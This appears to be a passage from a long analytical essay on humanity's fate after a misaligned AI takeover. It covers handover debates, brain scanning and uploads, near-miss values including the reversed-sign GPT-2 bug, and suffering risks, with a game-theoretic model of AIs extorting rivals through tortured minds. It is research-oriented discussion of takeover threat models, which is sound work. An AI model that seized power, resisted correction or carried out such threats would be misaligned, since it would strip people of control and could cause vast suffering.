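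Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* (Koutsakis and Giannakaki, 2024) calls his approach "highly problematic" even if people understand how the AI works, and worse if they don't. His defence is even weaker after a misaligned takeover, because an AI that seized power against everyone's wishes has already shown that it will override people for the wrong reasons, and they would have no way to correct it. Sparrow is right that the survivors would be unfree, but that doesn't make their lives bad overall. Someone who is dying of a curable disease today might gladly give up their freedom to be cured.

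Most people also have little say over history already. A person who lives under a dictator might experience the takeover mainly as a change of ruler. Bales's definition doesn't count humanity as disenfranchised even if one human tyrant decides everything, so humanity can lose its influence without most individuals losing any. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, and they admit that this number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people.

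People without much individual influence still benefit from living in a society that depends on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that human influence works partly through voting and consumer choice, and partly through less explicit mechanisms that AI could weaken as it replaces human labour and thought. Even a dictator needs soldiers, farmers and tax collectors, and has to keep enough of them alive and cooperative. Once AIs could do all this work, ordinary people would lose that protection.

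People also govern badly, and AIs might govern better. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AIs could be a grave mistake. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) says similar views are common among people who build AI. A developer at a large AI company told her that he expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying.

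Others consider survival without power a good outcome in itself. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. She asks how people could ever establish that, at what point most of humanity would have consented, and how people would remain useful to one another.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports such a handover, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has rejected it, though Williams doesn't believe him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, collects similar denials from people at OpenAI and Anthropic. He doesn't want a handover either, but he thinks that, apart from not building superintelligence, every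 alternative he has seen is worse or would collapse.

Supporters of a handover want people to choose a benevolent ruler, but after a misaligned takeover nobody would have chosen the AI or checked its values, so their views are weak evidence that life under it would be acceptable. The developer's comparison with death is still the relevant one for people who have already lost control, because they can no longer choose human rule. Bales similarly distinguishes between judging such a world in advance and judging it once it exists. If the AIs had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might then be fair for them to make most of the decisions, but that would not make it wise to create them.

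For someone who thinks a future is better the more good lives it contains, lost potential may be the most serious harm, since people would control almost none of the resources. Bales notes that how serious it is depends partly on whether the AIs would build something morally valuable with the rest. Comfortable disempowerment is a much smaller loss than extinction for someone who mainly cares about the people alive at the time.

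### How long could it last?

A complete loss of power can still be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki separate how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will lose it for good. Showing that a loss is permanent requires explaining why there is no longer a realistic way for people to regain power, and a long period without recovery isn't enough. After a takeover, the explanation would be that the AIs could defeat any attempt to regain power, although they could still decide to give some back.

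A commenter on Nesov's post calls this arrangement a "very fragile equilibrium", arguing that the AIs would use the resources for something else if they valued people a little less and would share power if they valued them a little more. This probably exaggerates the fragility. Suppose an AI would give up a millionth of its resources to keep people alive, and doing so takes only a billionth. Its concern for people could then become 1,000 times weaker before it had any reason to let them die.

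Small risks could still add up over centuries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even an aligned AI might not stay aligned, especially if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones. They fear that early success would make people complacent, as it has with nuclear deterrence, which they consider almost certain to fail in the long run. If humanity had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, it would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

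If the risk began at 0.1% a year and halved every century instead of staying constant, people would have about an 87% chance of surviving indefinitely, at least until resources ran out. The risk might well fall, because a ruling AI could become very good at keeping its goals intact. Nesov thinks that slight goodwill would last if the AIs were competent and coordinated enough to stop their descendants' values from drifting. The most dangerous period would then be the first few decades, when rival AIs might still be competing and might still see people as a threat.

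An AI that never changed its values would pose a different danger. Sparrow points out that fixing an AI's motivations makes its idea of people's interests more likely to diverge from theirs. People in the year 5000 might be safe but live under rules that an AI had worked out from what their ancestors wanted in the 2030s.

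## Philosophy of personal identity: people kept as data or simulations

An AI that had taken over might destroy people's bodies but keep data about them, which it could use to simulate them. Whether those people would still exist depends on what data the AI kept, how it used the data, and what makes someone the same person over time.

1. Stored scan: the AI records the structure of someone's brain but never runs it.
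2. Upload: the AI runs the scan as a program, which lives in a simulated world.
3. Replica: the AI has no scan, so it builds a mind resembling a dead person from letters, videos and other records.
4. New mind: the AI creates human-like minds that are not based on anyone in particular, perhaps for research.

### Why an AI might keep minds without bodies

Storing brain scans would take even fewer resources than running uploads. Turchin argues that an AI can't know which information will matter to its long-term survival, so it should keep all of it. He asks an AI that has to kill people to freeze or scan their brains first, so that it can bring them back if it finds a use for them.

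This is a good reason to keep some brains, but not necessarily eight billion. An AI curious about humans would probably learn a lot from the first thousand scans and very little from the last billion. An AI that hoped to sell people to aliens might keep more of them, since it couldn't know which ones a buyer would want.

Scientific interest could also lead an AI to run the minds. Shulman mentions people's scientific value in his replies to *But why would the AI kill us?*, and uploads would suit many experiments better than living people. An AI could start the same upload a thousand times, change one detail each time and compare the results. It could design new minds instead to learn how other evolved species might behave. Replicas would mainly interest an AI that wanted to bring back particular people whose brains had been lost. Turchin also asks a future AI to resurrect him from the digital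 traces he leaves behind.

Some AIs might want human-like minds for their own sake. One reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research expects that if an AI kept any human-related goals after a takeover, it would almost always satisfy them with crude simulated humans who constantly praised its work.

In one fictional scenario of a takeover in 2030, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its robots scan the victims' brains in case it wants to study or revive them. It also engineers human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything it does.

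### Storing eight billion brains

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates how much memory a computer would need to hold one human brain at different levels of detail. The table multiplies some of these estimates by eight billion. The last column shows how much the data would weigh if the AI stored it in DNA, which can in theory hold about 4.5 × 10²⁰ bytes per gram.

| What the record contains | One brain, in terabytes | Eight billion brains, in bytes | Weight in DNA |
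|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 4 × 10²³ | 1 kg |
| Every neuron and connection | 8,000 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 140 kg |
| Chemicals in each part of every neuron | 1 million | 8 × 10²⁷ | 18 tonnes |
| A full electron-microscope image | 1 billion | 8 × 10³⁰ | 18,000 tonnes |
| Position and speed of every molecule | 310 trillion | 2.5 × 10³⁶ | 5.5 billion tonnes |

The most detailed record is about six trillion times as large as the least detailed one. Even so, it would weigh only about a trillionth as much as Earth, so an AI already mining planets could easily store it. But freezing the brains would be more compact than recording every molecule, since eight billion brains weigh about 11 million tonnes.

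Turchin suggests that a few milligrams of advanced storage, holding exabytes of data, could preserve the information about humans. That is too little to store everyone's brain, because an exabyte is a million terabytes, enough for only 125 brains at 8,000 terabytes each.

Storage would be a bigger problem soon after a takeover. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) calculates that the raw images of one human brain, at a resolution of 18 nanometres, would fill 205.7 exabytes. Hard disks to hold them would cost about $2.26 billion at 2023 prices. Compression would greatly reduce the space needed. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe a method that shrinks electron-microscope images by up to 128 times and still lets researchers trace the neurons.

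Scanning would be slow too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the advanced microscopes that one American project is using. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging one in the same time would take roughly 100,000. An AI that killed everyone early on would therefore have to preserve the brains and scan them later with better machines. It would have to plan this before the killing began, because brains start to decay soon after death.

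Nobody knows how much detail a scan needs to capture a person. Zanichelli and colleagues say only experiments can settle this. The wiring between neurons might be nearly enough, or the scan might also have to include individual molecules, hormones and the brain's other cells. Current wiring maps mostly lack the chemical details that help determine how strongly one neuron affects another. If an AI kept only the wiring and destroyed the brains, it might later find that it could not bring anyone back. An AI that wanted to keep the option of reviving people would record more than it expected to need, but one that cared only slightly about preserving them might record much less.

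### Would the person survive?

On the psychological-continuity view, which goes back to John Locke, a future person is you if their memories, intentions and character carry on from yours in the right way. On the biological view, you are a human animal and last only as long as that animal lives. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is whether someone has these mental links to you, whatever produced them, rather than whether that person is you. The links can be stronger or weaker, and more than one future person can have them.

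The table applies each view to someone whose body the AI has destroyed.

| What the AI keeps | Psychological continuity | Biological view | Parfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored scan | No, unless the AI runs it | No | Nothing that matters, unless the AI runs it |
| One upload | Yes, on most versions | No | About as good as survival |
| Several uploads of the same person | Disputed | No | About as good as survival |
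| A replica | Probably not | No | A little, if the records are very good |
| New minds | No | No | Nothing that matters |

If the AI stores a scan of a person but never runs it, the views make no practical difference, because the person has no further experiences on any of them. The scan only preserves the possibility of bringing the person back.

The views disagree most about uploads. Mapping a brain's connections currently means preserving it with chemicals after death, cutting it into very thin slices and photographing each one. On the biological view, a person scanned this way is dead and the upload is somebody else. Parfit imagined a similar case, in which a machine records a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it and builds an exact copy on Mars. He thought this was about as good as ordinary survival. If the AI could scan people harmlessly and left them alive, they would survive on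 the biological view too, but only because their bodies were still alive.

Many people would find it less frightening to have their neurons replaced gradually while they stayed awake than to be scanned and copied. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two procedures are equivalent for identity. One argument for this starts with a replacement that takes ten years, which you survive, and speeds it up to a year, a day and a second. There is no obvious speed at which you would start to die, and the fastest version is hardly different from destroying the brain and switching on a copy. But someone who is sure that copying kills could accept the equivalence and conclude that gradual replacement kills too.

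Running several copies of a person is a problem for the psychological view. Two uploads of you would soon have different experiences, so they can't both be the same person. Some philosophers therefore say that you survive only if there is exactly one continuation of you. Whether you survived in one data centre would then depend on whether the AI had started another copy near a different star. Parfit thought it made no sense to care whether another copy existed, because having two continuations is very different from having none.

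Others think that one person can branch into several. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving brains for possible revival, contrasts this idea with the view that identity consists mainly of memories. On the memory view, deleting a copy might sometimes be acceptable if its memories survive elsewhere. If an AI experimented on an upload for a day, deleted it and restarted it from the previous day's scan, the person would, on this view, have lost only a day. But if the upload was conscious, it would still have gone through the experiment.

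A replica has a much weaker claim to be the original person. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. A superintelligence with far more records might guess better. But many different brains could have produced the same records, and a replica could not tell its real memories from the AI's guesses.

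Creating new minds would not save anyone alive today. Those minds might still be people, and an AI could create far more of them than there are humans now.

### Would an upload be conscious?

Sandberg and Bostrom define a "mind emulation" as a brain emulation accurate enough to produce the experiences of a mind, and a "person emulation" as one that reproduces a particular mind. They leave the philosophy of mind to later work, so their definitions don't establish that an accurate program would be conscious.

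One argument that a simulated person would be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose a surgeon replaces your neurons one at a time with chips that respond in the same way. Your behaviour never changes, and you keep saying that you feel everything as before. If your experience were fading, you would be badly wrong about your own mind without any fault in your reasoning. Chalmers found this implausible and concluded that the experience would probably remain.

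John Searle argued that a computer model of a brain need not produce a mind, just as a model of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly argues that consciousness is a property of living systems rather than of computation.

Asking the uploads would not resolve this. One respondent to the biostasis survey said that "Identity is as identity does", and that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. That is true, but the emulation would say the same things whether or not it felt anything. A superintelligence might know the answer, but an AI that only wanted human-like minds to exist might have no reason to find out.

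If uploads aren't conscious, they can't suffer, but uploading doesn't save anyone in the sense most people care about. If they are conscious, their welfare depends largely on how the AI treats them. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an "adequate" simulated environment, in which researchers could test an emulation, from a convincing one that feels nearly real. They think someone might adapt to the adequate version but would probably find it confining or lacking in sensory stimulation. A convincing world would take only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to run the brain, but an AI that ran emulations only for experimental results might not provide one.

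*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* notes that people may have more to fear from an upload running on a hostile party's computer if they believe the upload would be them. Someone who holds the biological view might be horrified by what happened to their upload but would not expect to experience it.

### Consent and the word "death"

Greenblatt avoids choosing a theory of identity by using consent as his test. The test also covers objections to what happens afterwards, so an upload made without consent counts as a death if the person would reject it because they strongly disliked their new life.

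Greenblatt's rule can give opposite results for two people who go through the same procedure: someone who holds the biological view might count as dead, while someone who rejects it counts as alive. This is a reasonable way to measure harm when philosophers disagree and the people concerned have their own views, though it would be strange as a theory of identity. The rule is less clear about stored scans, because Greenblatt describes an upload as a brain that has been both digitised and emulated. He leaves out new humans the AI creates later if they don't really derive from people alive now.

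Consent would also mean little if the AI threatened to kill anyone who refused. Consent to life-saving surgery is different because the surgeon didn't cause the disease. The AI couldn't fix the problem by editing uploads until they approved, because Greenblatt counts such changes as death too.

Soares expects most ways of storing and reviving people to include a step that most people would call death. In the discussion of his post, he put restoration by aliens among several "exotic afterlives". He argued that most people say they believe in an afterlife but still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it. This is a fair defence of calling the outcome death when the AI destroys everyone's body and may never run the scans. It is less convincing if people wake up the next day as uploads in a familiar world, although anyone who holds the biological view would still call that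 death.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi would reward an AI with 10 planets for leaving people alone, but only two for keeping them as uploads. He would give the two planets only if friendly superintelligences assured him that the uploads had experiences like those of physical people. But he doesn't object to uploading as such, and might give an extra reward to an AI that left people alone and also ran a pleasant simulated afterlife for uploads of those who wanted one.

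The smaller reward could change what some AIs do. Suppose leaving people alone loses an AI one planet if its world is real, while running uploads loses it almost nothing. If *p* is the probability that humans are testing it in a simulation, leaving people alone is better for the AI than uploading them if

10*p* − (1 − *p*) > 2*p*, which means *p* > 1/9.

Without Matolcsi's offer for uploads, the threshold would be 1/11, so an AI that put the chance at 10% would leave people alone. With the offer, that AI would do better to kill them and run their uploads. AIs that put the chance below 1/11 would kill everyone either way, but the offer gives them a reason to run uploads.

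## Theory and a software accident: almost the right values

An AI could keep people alive, share nearly all their values and still give them a terrible future because of one flaw in its goals. Writers on AI call this a near miss. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that a misaligned AI would care about people even slightly, but if one did, the survivors' lives would depend on how that care was flawed.

### Every value but one

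In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence with every human value except a taste for novelty. It would work out the best possible day and repeat it forever. If the survivors got bored, it might wipe their memories every night.

Such an AI might stop seeking variety once it no longer expected to find anything better, as Yudkowsky explains in *In Praise of Boredom*. People want new experiences for their own sake, whereas an ideal planner tries new things only to find better ones. Once it was sure it had found the best restaurant in town, it would eat there every night. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of the 2009 essay, he rated the chance that an evolved alien species would share our kind of boredom as medium, and the chance that a carelessly programmed AI would share it as low.

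Some readers objected that an AI capable of building fusion reactors and dismantling planets could hardly be dull. Others thought the outcome would be dull only if a single AI had complete control, because competing AIs would produce more variety. They may be right about the universe as a whole, but interesting machines elsewhere wouldn't help people who are living the same day over and over.

### Distorted care

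In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe several AIs that try to give people what they want, with bad results. An AI that granted wishes could keep people apart so that nobody could wish everyone else dead, but most people might still ruin their own minds or lives with foolish wishes. An AI that satisfied every preference people have today would serve their spite as well as their love, and might fill the world with cruelty that they would otherwise have outgrown.

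Nesov's simple form of kindness, leaving people alone with some resources, has its own danger. If the AI uploaded everyone into a simulated world and never interfered, the first uploads who learned to control the simulation could rule the others until the stars burned out.

An AI that did interfere could govern by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. That would be a hardship, just as it would be for us to live under the values of the 1720s, when slavery was legal in much of the world. The AI could also redesign people, as Soares thinks humans might redesign wild animals. He and Yudkowsky suggest in *If Anyone Builds It* that it might create a new breed of humans without music or loneliness. People who never felt lonely would have one less reason to seek each other out, even if removing loneliness looked kind.

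Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations, not predictions. An AI that asked people what they wanted, as Christiano expects a kind one to do, would avoid some of these mistakes, since few people would ask to lose music or live under a dictator. Asking would help less with frozen values, because most of the people who would suffer under them haven't been born yet.

### When leaving something out is ruinous

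Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete goal must end badly. In their model, people care about *L* features of the world, and *s* lists the amount of each. People's wellbeing, *U*(*s*), rises with every feature. A world is possible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every feature, so once all the resources are in use, more of one feature means less of another. The AI's goal depends on only *J* of the features (*J* < *L*), and the AI pursues it as far as it can.

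If the AI settles on a final state, every feature omitted from its goal will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the AI could reduce that feature further and use the freed resources for something in its goal. The main theorem shows that for any level of wellbeing, however terrible, the AI will under certain conditions eventually push people down to that level or below it.

For example, suppose people value safety, *x*, and freedom, *y*, which share a limit of *x* + *y* ≤ 6. Their wellbeing is

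*U* = 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ,

so each extra unit of either good is worth half as much as the one before. The AI's goal includes only safety. Zero is an arbitrary point on each scale, and a negative amount simply means very little.

| What the AI has done | Safety | Freedom | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| Used all the idle resources | 3 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Traded away 3 units of freedom | 6 | 0 | 0.98 |
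| Traded away 7 units | 10 | −4 | −14 |
| Traded away 13 units | 16 | −10 | −1,022 |

At first the AI makes people better off by using resources that were idle. After that, it makes them safer by taking away freedom, though the extra safety hardly matters to them.

The theorem requires that going too far in any direction leads to a world that is impossible or bad. Formally, for every *u*, the possible worlds with *U* ≥ *u* must form a closed and bounded set. If wellbeing were *x* + *y*, this condition would fail, because the AI could exchange any amount of freedom for an equal amount of safety and leave people just as well off.

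The omitted feature must also be able to fall far enough. If freedom could not go below 0, people would end up at 0.98, which is worse than where they started but not a catastrophe. Much of what living people value can fall no further once they are dead, so their losses might not literally be unlimited. But if the AI's goal omits breathable air, the lower limit is no air at all, which would kill everyone. The AI must also keep seeking more of what its goal includes. If it wanted only 3 units of safety, it would stop at the best point in the table.

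Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an AI with an incomplete goal can still do good if it leaves the omitted features alone. In the example, it would hold freedom at 3, raise safety to 3 and stop. But it is hard to make an AI protect things that nobody has thought to mention. People could also keep updating the goal as they noticed problems, if the AI worked slowly enough for them to react and didn't resist the changes. After a takeover, the AI would have no need to accept those changes.

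*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds a condition under which even a goal that depends on everything people value can be catastrophic. In the example, an AI that maximised 2*x* + *y*, where *x* is safety and *y* is freedom, would place some value on freedom but would still gain by trading it for safety forever.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers wouldn't have to list every value if they could build an AI that wanted to do what people mean. It could study people and learn that they value freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity might build such an AI one day, but not with today's methods.

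### The reversed sign

Because of a programming error, OpenAI once trained a model to do the opposite of what its developers wanted. The researchers were teaching GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of fiction in a positive, happy way (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Raters picked the best of four continuations, and a second model learned to predict their choices. The researchers rewarded GPT-2 for text that this second model scored highly, and penalised it for straying too far from ordinary writing. They told the raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful.

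A rewrite of the code then introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural English while it learned to produce what the raters liked least. It soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests letting any rater stop the training, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

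The accident shows that a skilled team can make a sign error, and that the resulting model can still write fluent, purposeful text. It also shows how careful instructions can backfire, since the model learned to produce explicit text because the researchers had told raters to mark it down. The researchers called the output "maximally bad", but it was bad only by the standard of a narrow task, in which raters judged the mood of short passages. Those judgments are very far from a full account of human values. GPT-2 also had no power over anyone, and anyone reading its output during training would have seen the problem at once.

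In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion prompted by the accident, one participant put the chance that an AI starting training with no knowledge and a reversed goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed at under one in a million. The participant thought it would probably learn nothing. Another lowered an initial estimate of roughly one in 3,000 by a factor of ten, but still worried about negligent developers and AIs that learn faster than expected.

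The lower estimate depends on the AI starting out ignorant, but GPT-2 could already write when its reward training began, and today's models know far more by that stage. The participant agreed that a sign error would be a more plausible cause of disaster if developers gave a goal to an AI that was already very capable, but doubted that such an AI would follow a programmed goal so literally.

### Worse than indifference

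Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, argues on his website Reducing Suffering that slightly misaligned AIs might cause much more suffering than AIs whose goals have nothing to do with people. An AI with almost human values may create enormous numbers of human-like minds and get something about them wrong, whereas an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't value creating minds.

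In Tomasik's simplest example, an AI has a perfect description of human values, *V*, and an error makes it maximise −*V*. It would fill every galaxy it could reach with whatever people consider most terrible. In a milder example, people ask for as many happy minds as possible, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik expects the second AI to cause far less suffering with the same resources, because it isn't trying to cause any.

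If he is right, partial progress on alignment could increase this particular risk. Without any alignment research, AIs' values would probably be too far from human values for a near miss, and if the research fully succeeded, their values would have no flaw. The risk would be highest at some point in between, so the effect of further research depends on whether the field has passed that point.

Even a tiny chance of a reversed goal could matter to someone who cares mainly about suffering. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that wanted to prevent suffering could remove at most that millionth, while a reversed one would create nearly all the rest. On these figures, giving an AI the goal of preventing suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and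 has no settled opinion on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good.

He isn't sure that near misses are worse overall either. An AI with roughly human values might at least avoid creating the most extreme agony, whereas a paperclip-maker would simulate people in unbearable pain if that helped it make paperclips.

### Keeping the worst outcome out of reach

*Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, recommends keeping AI designs far from any that could lead to a fate worse than death. An AI with an exact description of human values would break this rule. A sign error could make it pursue the outcome that description ranks worst, and a rival could threaten it with the same outcome.

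One possible safeguard is a decoy, though Arbital explains why it would fail. Developers could write the AI's goal so that the worst possible event is a certain meaningless string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe with pieces of paper, which would kill everyone but wouldn't torment them. But the AI would realise that the string was a danger only because its own goal mentioned it, and would leave the decoy out when it designed its successor.

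Arbital suggests leaving fates worse than death out of the AI's goal. Suppose an AI scores a good life at 1, death at −1 and torment at −1,000. If the signs are reversed, torment scores 1,000 and ranks far above the other outcomes. If developers instead score both death and torment at −1, an AI with reversed signs has no reason to prefer torment, and killing people would probably take fewer resources than tormenting them.

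This would also make the AI worse at helping people when nothing had gone wrong. A commenter on the page points out that it would refuse a severely ill person who begged to die, and would not care whether humanity faced extinction or something worse. Another doubts that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, because valuing freedom from pain involves comparing it with pain. Today's models are trained on a great deal of text about torture, so developers could at most keep torture out of the models' goals.

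*Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues that avoiding a range of bad outcomes is easier than achieving one very specific good one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists research on designs that make near misses less likely as one of the most robust ways to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Such designs wouldn't stop a misaligned AI from killing people, but they could make an error less likely to leave people worse off than dead.

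### How precise a near miss has to be

A reversed sign would produce the worst outcome only if developers got almost everything else right. As a participant in the forum discussion pointed out, the AI would need a correct description of human values and the ability to pursue them very well. With a poor description, it would probably use people for fuel and building material. This is a strong reply to the fear of a reversed sign, but a much weaker reply to the fear of edited people or frozen values. An AI could cause either of those outcomes in many ways, and would need only enough concern for people to keep them alive.

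Small flaws need not be disastrous either. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, accepts that developers who knew what they were doing could build an AI with some tolerance for error.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that lacks only a taste for novelty implausible. They argue that engineers who could give an AI every other human value could almost surely keep it from acting until they had added the last one. If so, a takeover would suggest that the developers were less skilled than that, and that the AI's values were wrong in more than one way.

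That argument assumes the two skills go together. Training on human writing might give an AI many humane values without making it willing to let people correct the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves consider this willingness much more important in practice than getting every value right, and expect it to become harder to maintain as AIs grow more capable.

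## Game theory and scenario analysis: how a takeover could cause mass suffering

An AI could cause suffering on a vast scale even without almost human values. It might create minds that suffer while they work, hurt people to put pressure on a rival, or have human suffering as a goal in itself. Game theory can help explain when a threat would benefit whoever makes it and how it could go wrong, but not how likely an AI is to be in a position to make one.

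### What counts as an s-risk

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Most minds might still be happy in such a future. They call a worse case a "net suffering outcome", in which lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness at some point. In the worst case, lives filled mostly with suffering are the more numerous even when counting everyone who will ever live.

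The number of suffering minds could be enormous because AIs could create so many minds. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion of them suffered terribly, that would be 10 trillion minds, more than 1,000 times the number of people alive today.

The people alive at the takeover are too few for their suffering alone to be an s-risk, unless the AI kept them alive for a very long time. About 117 billion people have ever been born, so a lifetime of agony for all eight billion now alive would be appalling but would not vastly exceed the suffering in history. An AI could also kill everyone painlessly and then cause an s-risk by creating minds that suffer.

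### By-product, strategy and desire

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts s-risks by how they come about. Incidental s-risks are by-products of an agent pursuing some other goal. In agential s-risks, an agent causes suffering on purpose. Natural s-risks, such as wild animals suffering on many planets, involve no powerful agent. Baumann finds natural s-risks less worrying, and a takeover would not cause them.

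An agent that causes suffering on purpose may want the suffering itself, or may only be carrying out a threat it made to get something else. The table lists these motives separately because they depend on different conditions.

| Cause | What has to be true | Weakest condition | Likely victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering workers | AIs create vast numbers of workers that can suffer, suffering makes them more useful, and the AIs don't mind | Suffering makes them more useful | New minds, perhaps uploads |
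| Experiments and simulations | AIs need huge numbers of simulations, detailed enough to be conscious, and don't mind if they suffer | Rougher models wouldn't do | New minds and uploads |
| Threats | Another powerful party cares about the victims, the AI commits itself to a threat, and the other party refuses | Bargaining fails | Whoever the other party cares about |
| Spite, cruelty or punishment | An AI wants others to suffer, goes on wanting it, and wants a great many victims | The AI wants this at all | People alive at the takeover, or new minds |

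### Suffering as a by-product

Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, so it may be a simple way to make a creature avoid damage. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence might build workers that feel pain if this was the most efficient way to make them serve its goals. The workers might feel little pleasure to make up for the pain. According to a theory by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that planned everything centrally might need the specific responses but have little use for workers who built up their own skills and friendships.

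AIs might also use uploads as labour. Bostrom imagines one that feels as if it were running on a steep treadmill, with no break until it dies more than 49 years later. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploads to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his argument works only if economic pressure happens to favour happy workers.

However, a superintelligence might not find pain useful, because an engineer can start again with a different design, while evolution could only modify existing animals. The philosopher David Pearce suggests that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", moving from pleasant states to even more pleasant ones. Sotala and Gloor also discuss an essay that calls people "not evil, just lazy". By this reasoning, farmers might stop keeping animals in miserable conditions if growing meat from cells became more efficient.

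Factory farming is also a warning, because people have relied on it while waiting for something better. An indifferent AI could likewise cause enormous suffering before it found a better design, and it might keep the old one if replacing it took more resources than the improvement was worth.

The number of victims also depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If quite simple learning programs can suffer, an indifferent AI could create huge numbers of victims without noticing. There might be far fewer if suffering requires a specific kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger suggests.

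Baumann's other examples of by-products include simulations that an AI runs to study human psychology or predict what another agent will do. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how likely it is to meet aliens, which would repeat the suffering of the animals. But an AI might learn what it wanted from models too rough to be conscious, just as weather forecasters learn a great deal without simulating every molecule of air.

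### A threat with numbers

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches s-risks, considers several deliberately caused s-risks to be among the largest when weighted by probability. Its *Research* page lists a 2024 plan concerned mainly with suffering that AIs create deliberately during conflicts with each other. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the group, treats carrying out a threat as a failure of cooperation because it harms the target and usually the threatener too.

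After a takeover, people would have almost nothing to hand over, so anyone holding them hostage would have to make demands of someone with power who cared about them, such as a rival AI, aliens, or humans who had kept control elsewhere. Greenblatt adds in notes for Redwood Research that another party could reward the AI for carrying out a threat, which would probably leave people worse off than dead. An AI's slight concern for people would give it a reason to spare them, but would also give its rivals a reason to hurt them.

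Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI A demands resources from AI B that are worth 10 to each of them. A threatens to create minds in agony if B refuses, which would be as bad for B as losing resources worth 100. Carrying out the threat would use up resources worth 2 to A.

| | B gives in | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens and means it | A +10, B −10 | A −2, B −100 |
| A makes no threat | 0 each | 0 each |

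If *q* is the probability that B will give in, a threat pays on average if

10*q* > 2(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 1/6.

But once B has refused, A has no reason to carry out the threat, because it would gain nothing and lose 2 more. If B knows this, it can safely refuse, and if A expects B to refuse, it won't bother to threaten.

Clifton describes several ways a threat could become credible. A might carry out some threats to build a reputation for later encounters. It might remove its own ability to back down, for instance by having a machine with fixed instructions carry out the threat. It might also have picked up human habits. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People typically reject unfair offers even though they lose money by doing so, and A would similarly make itself worse off by carrying out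 its threat.

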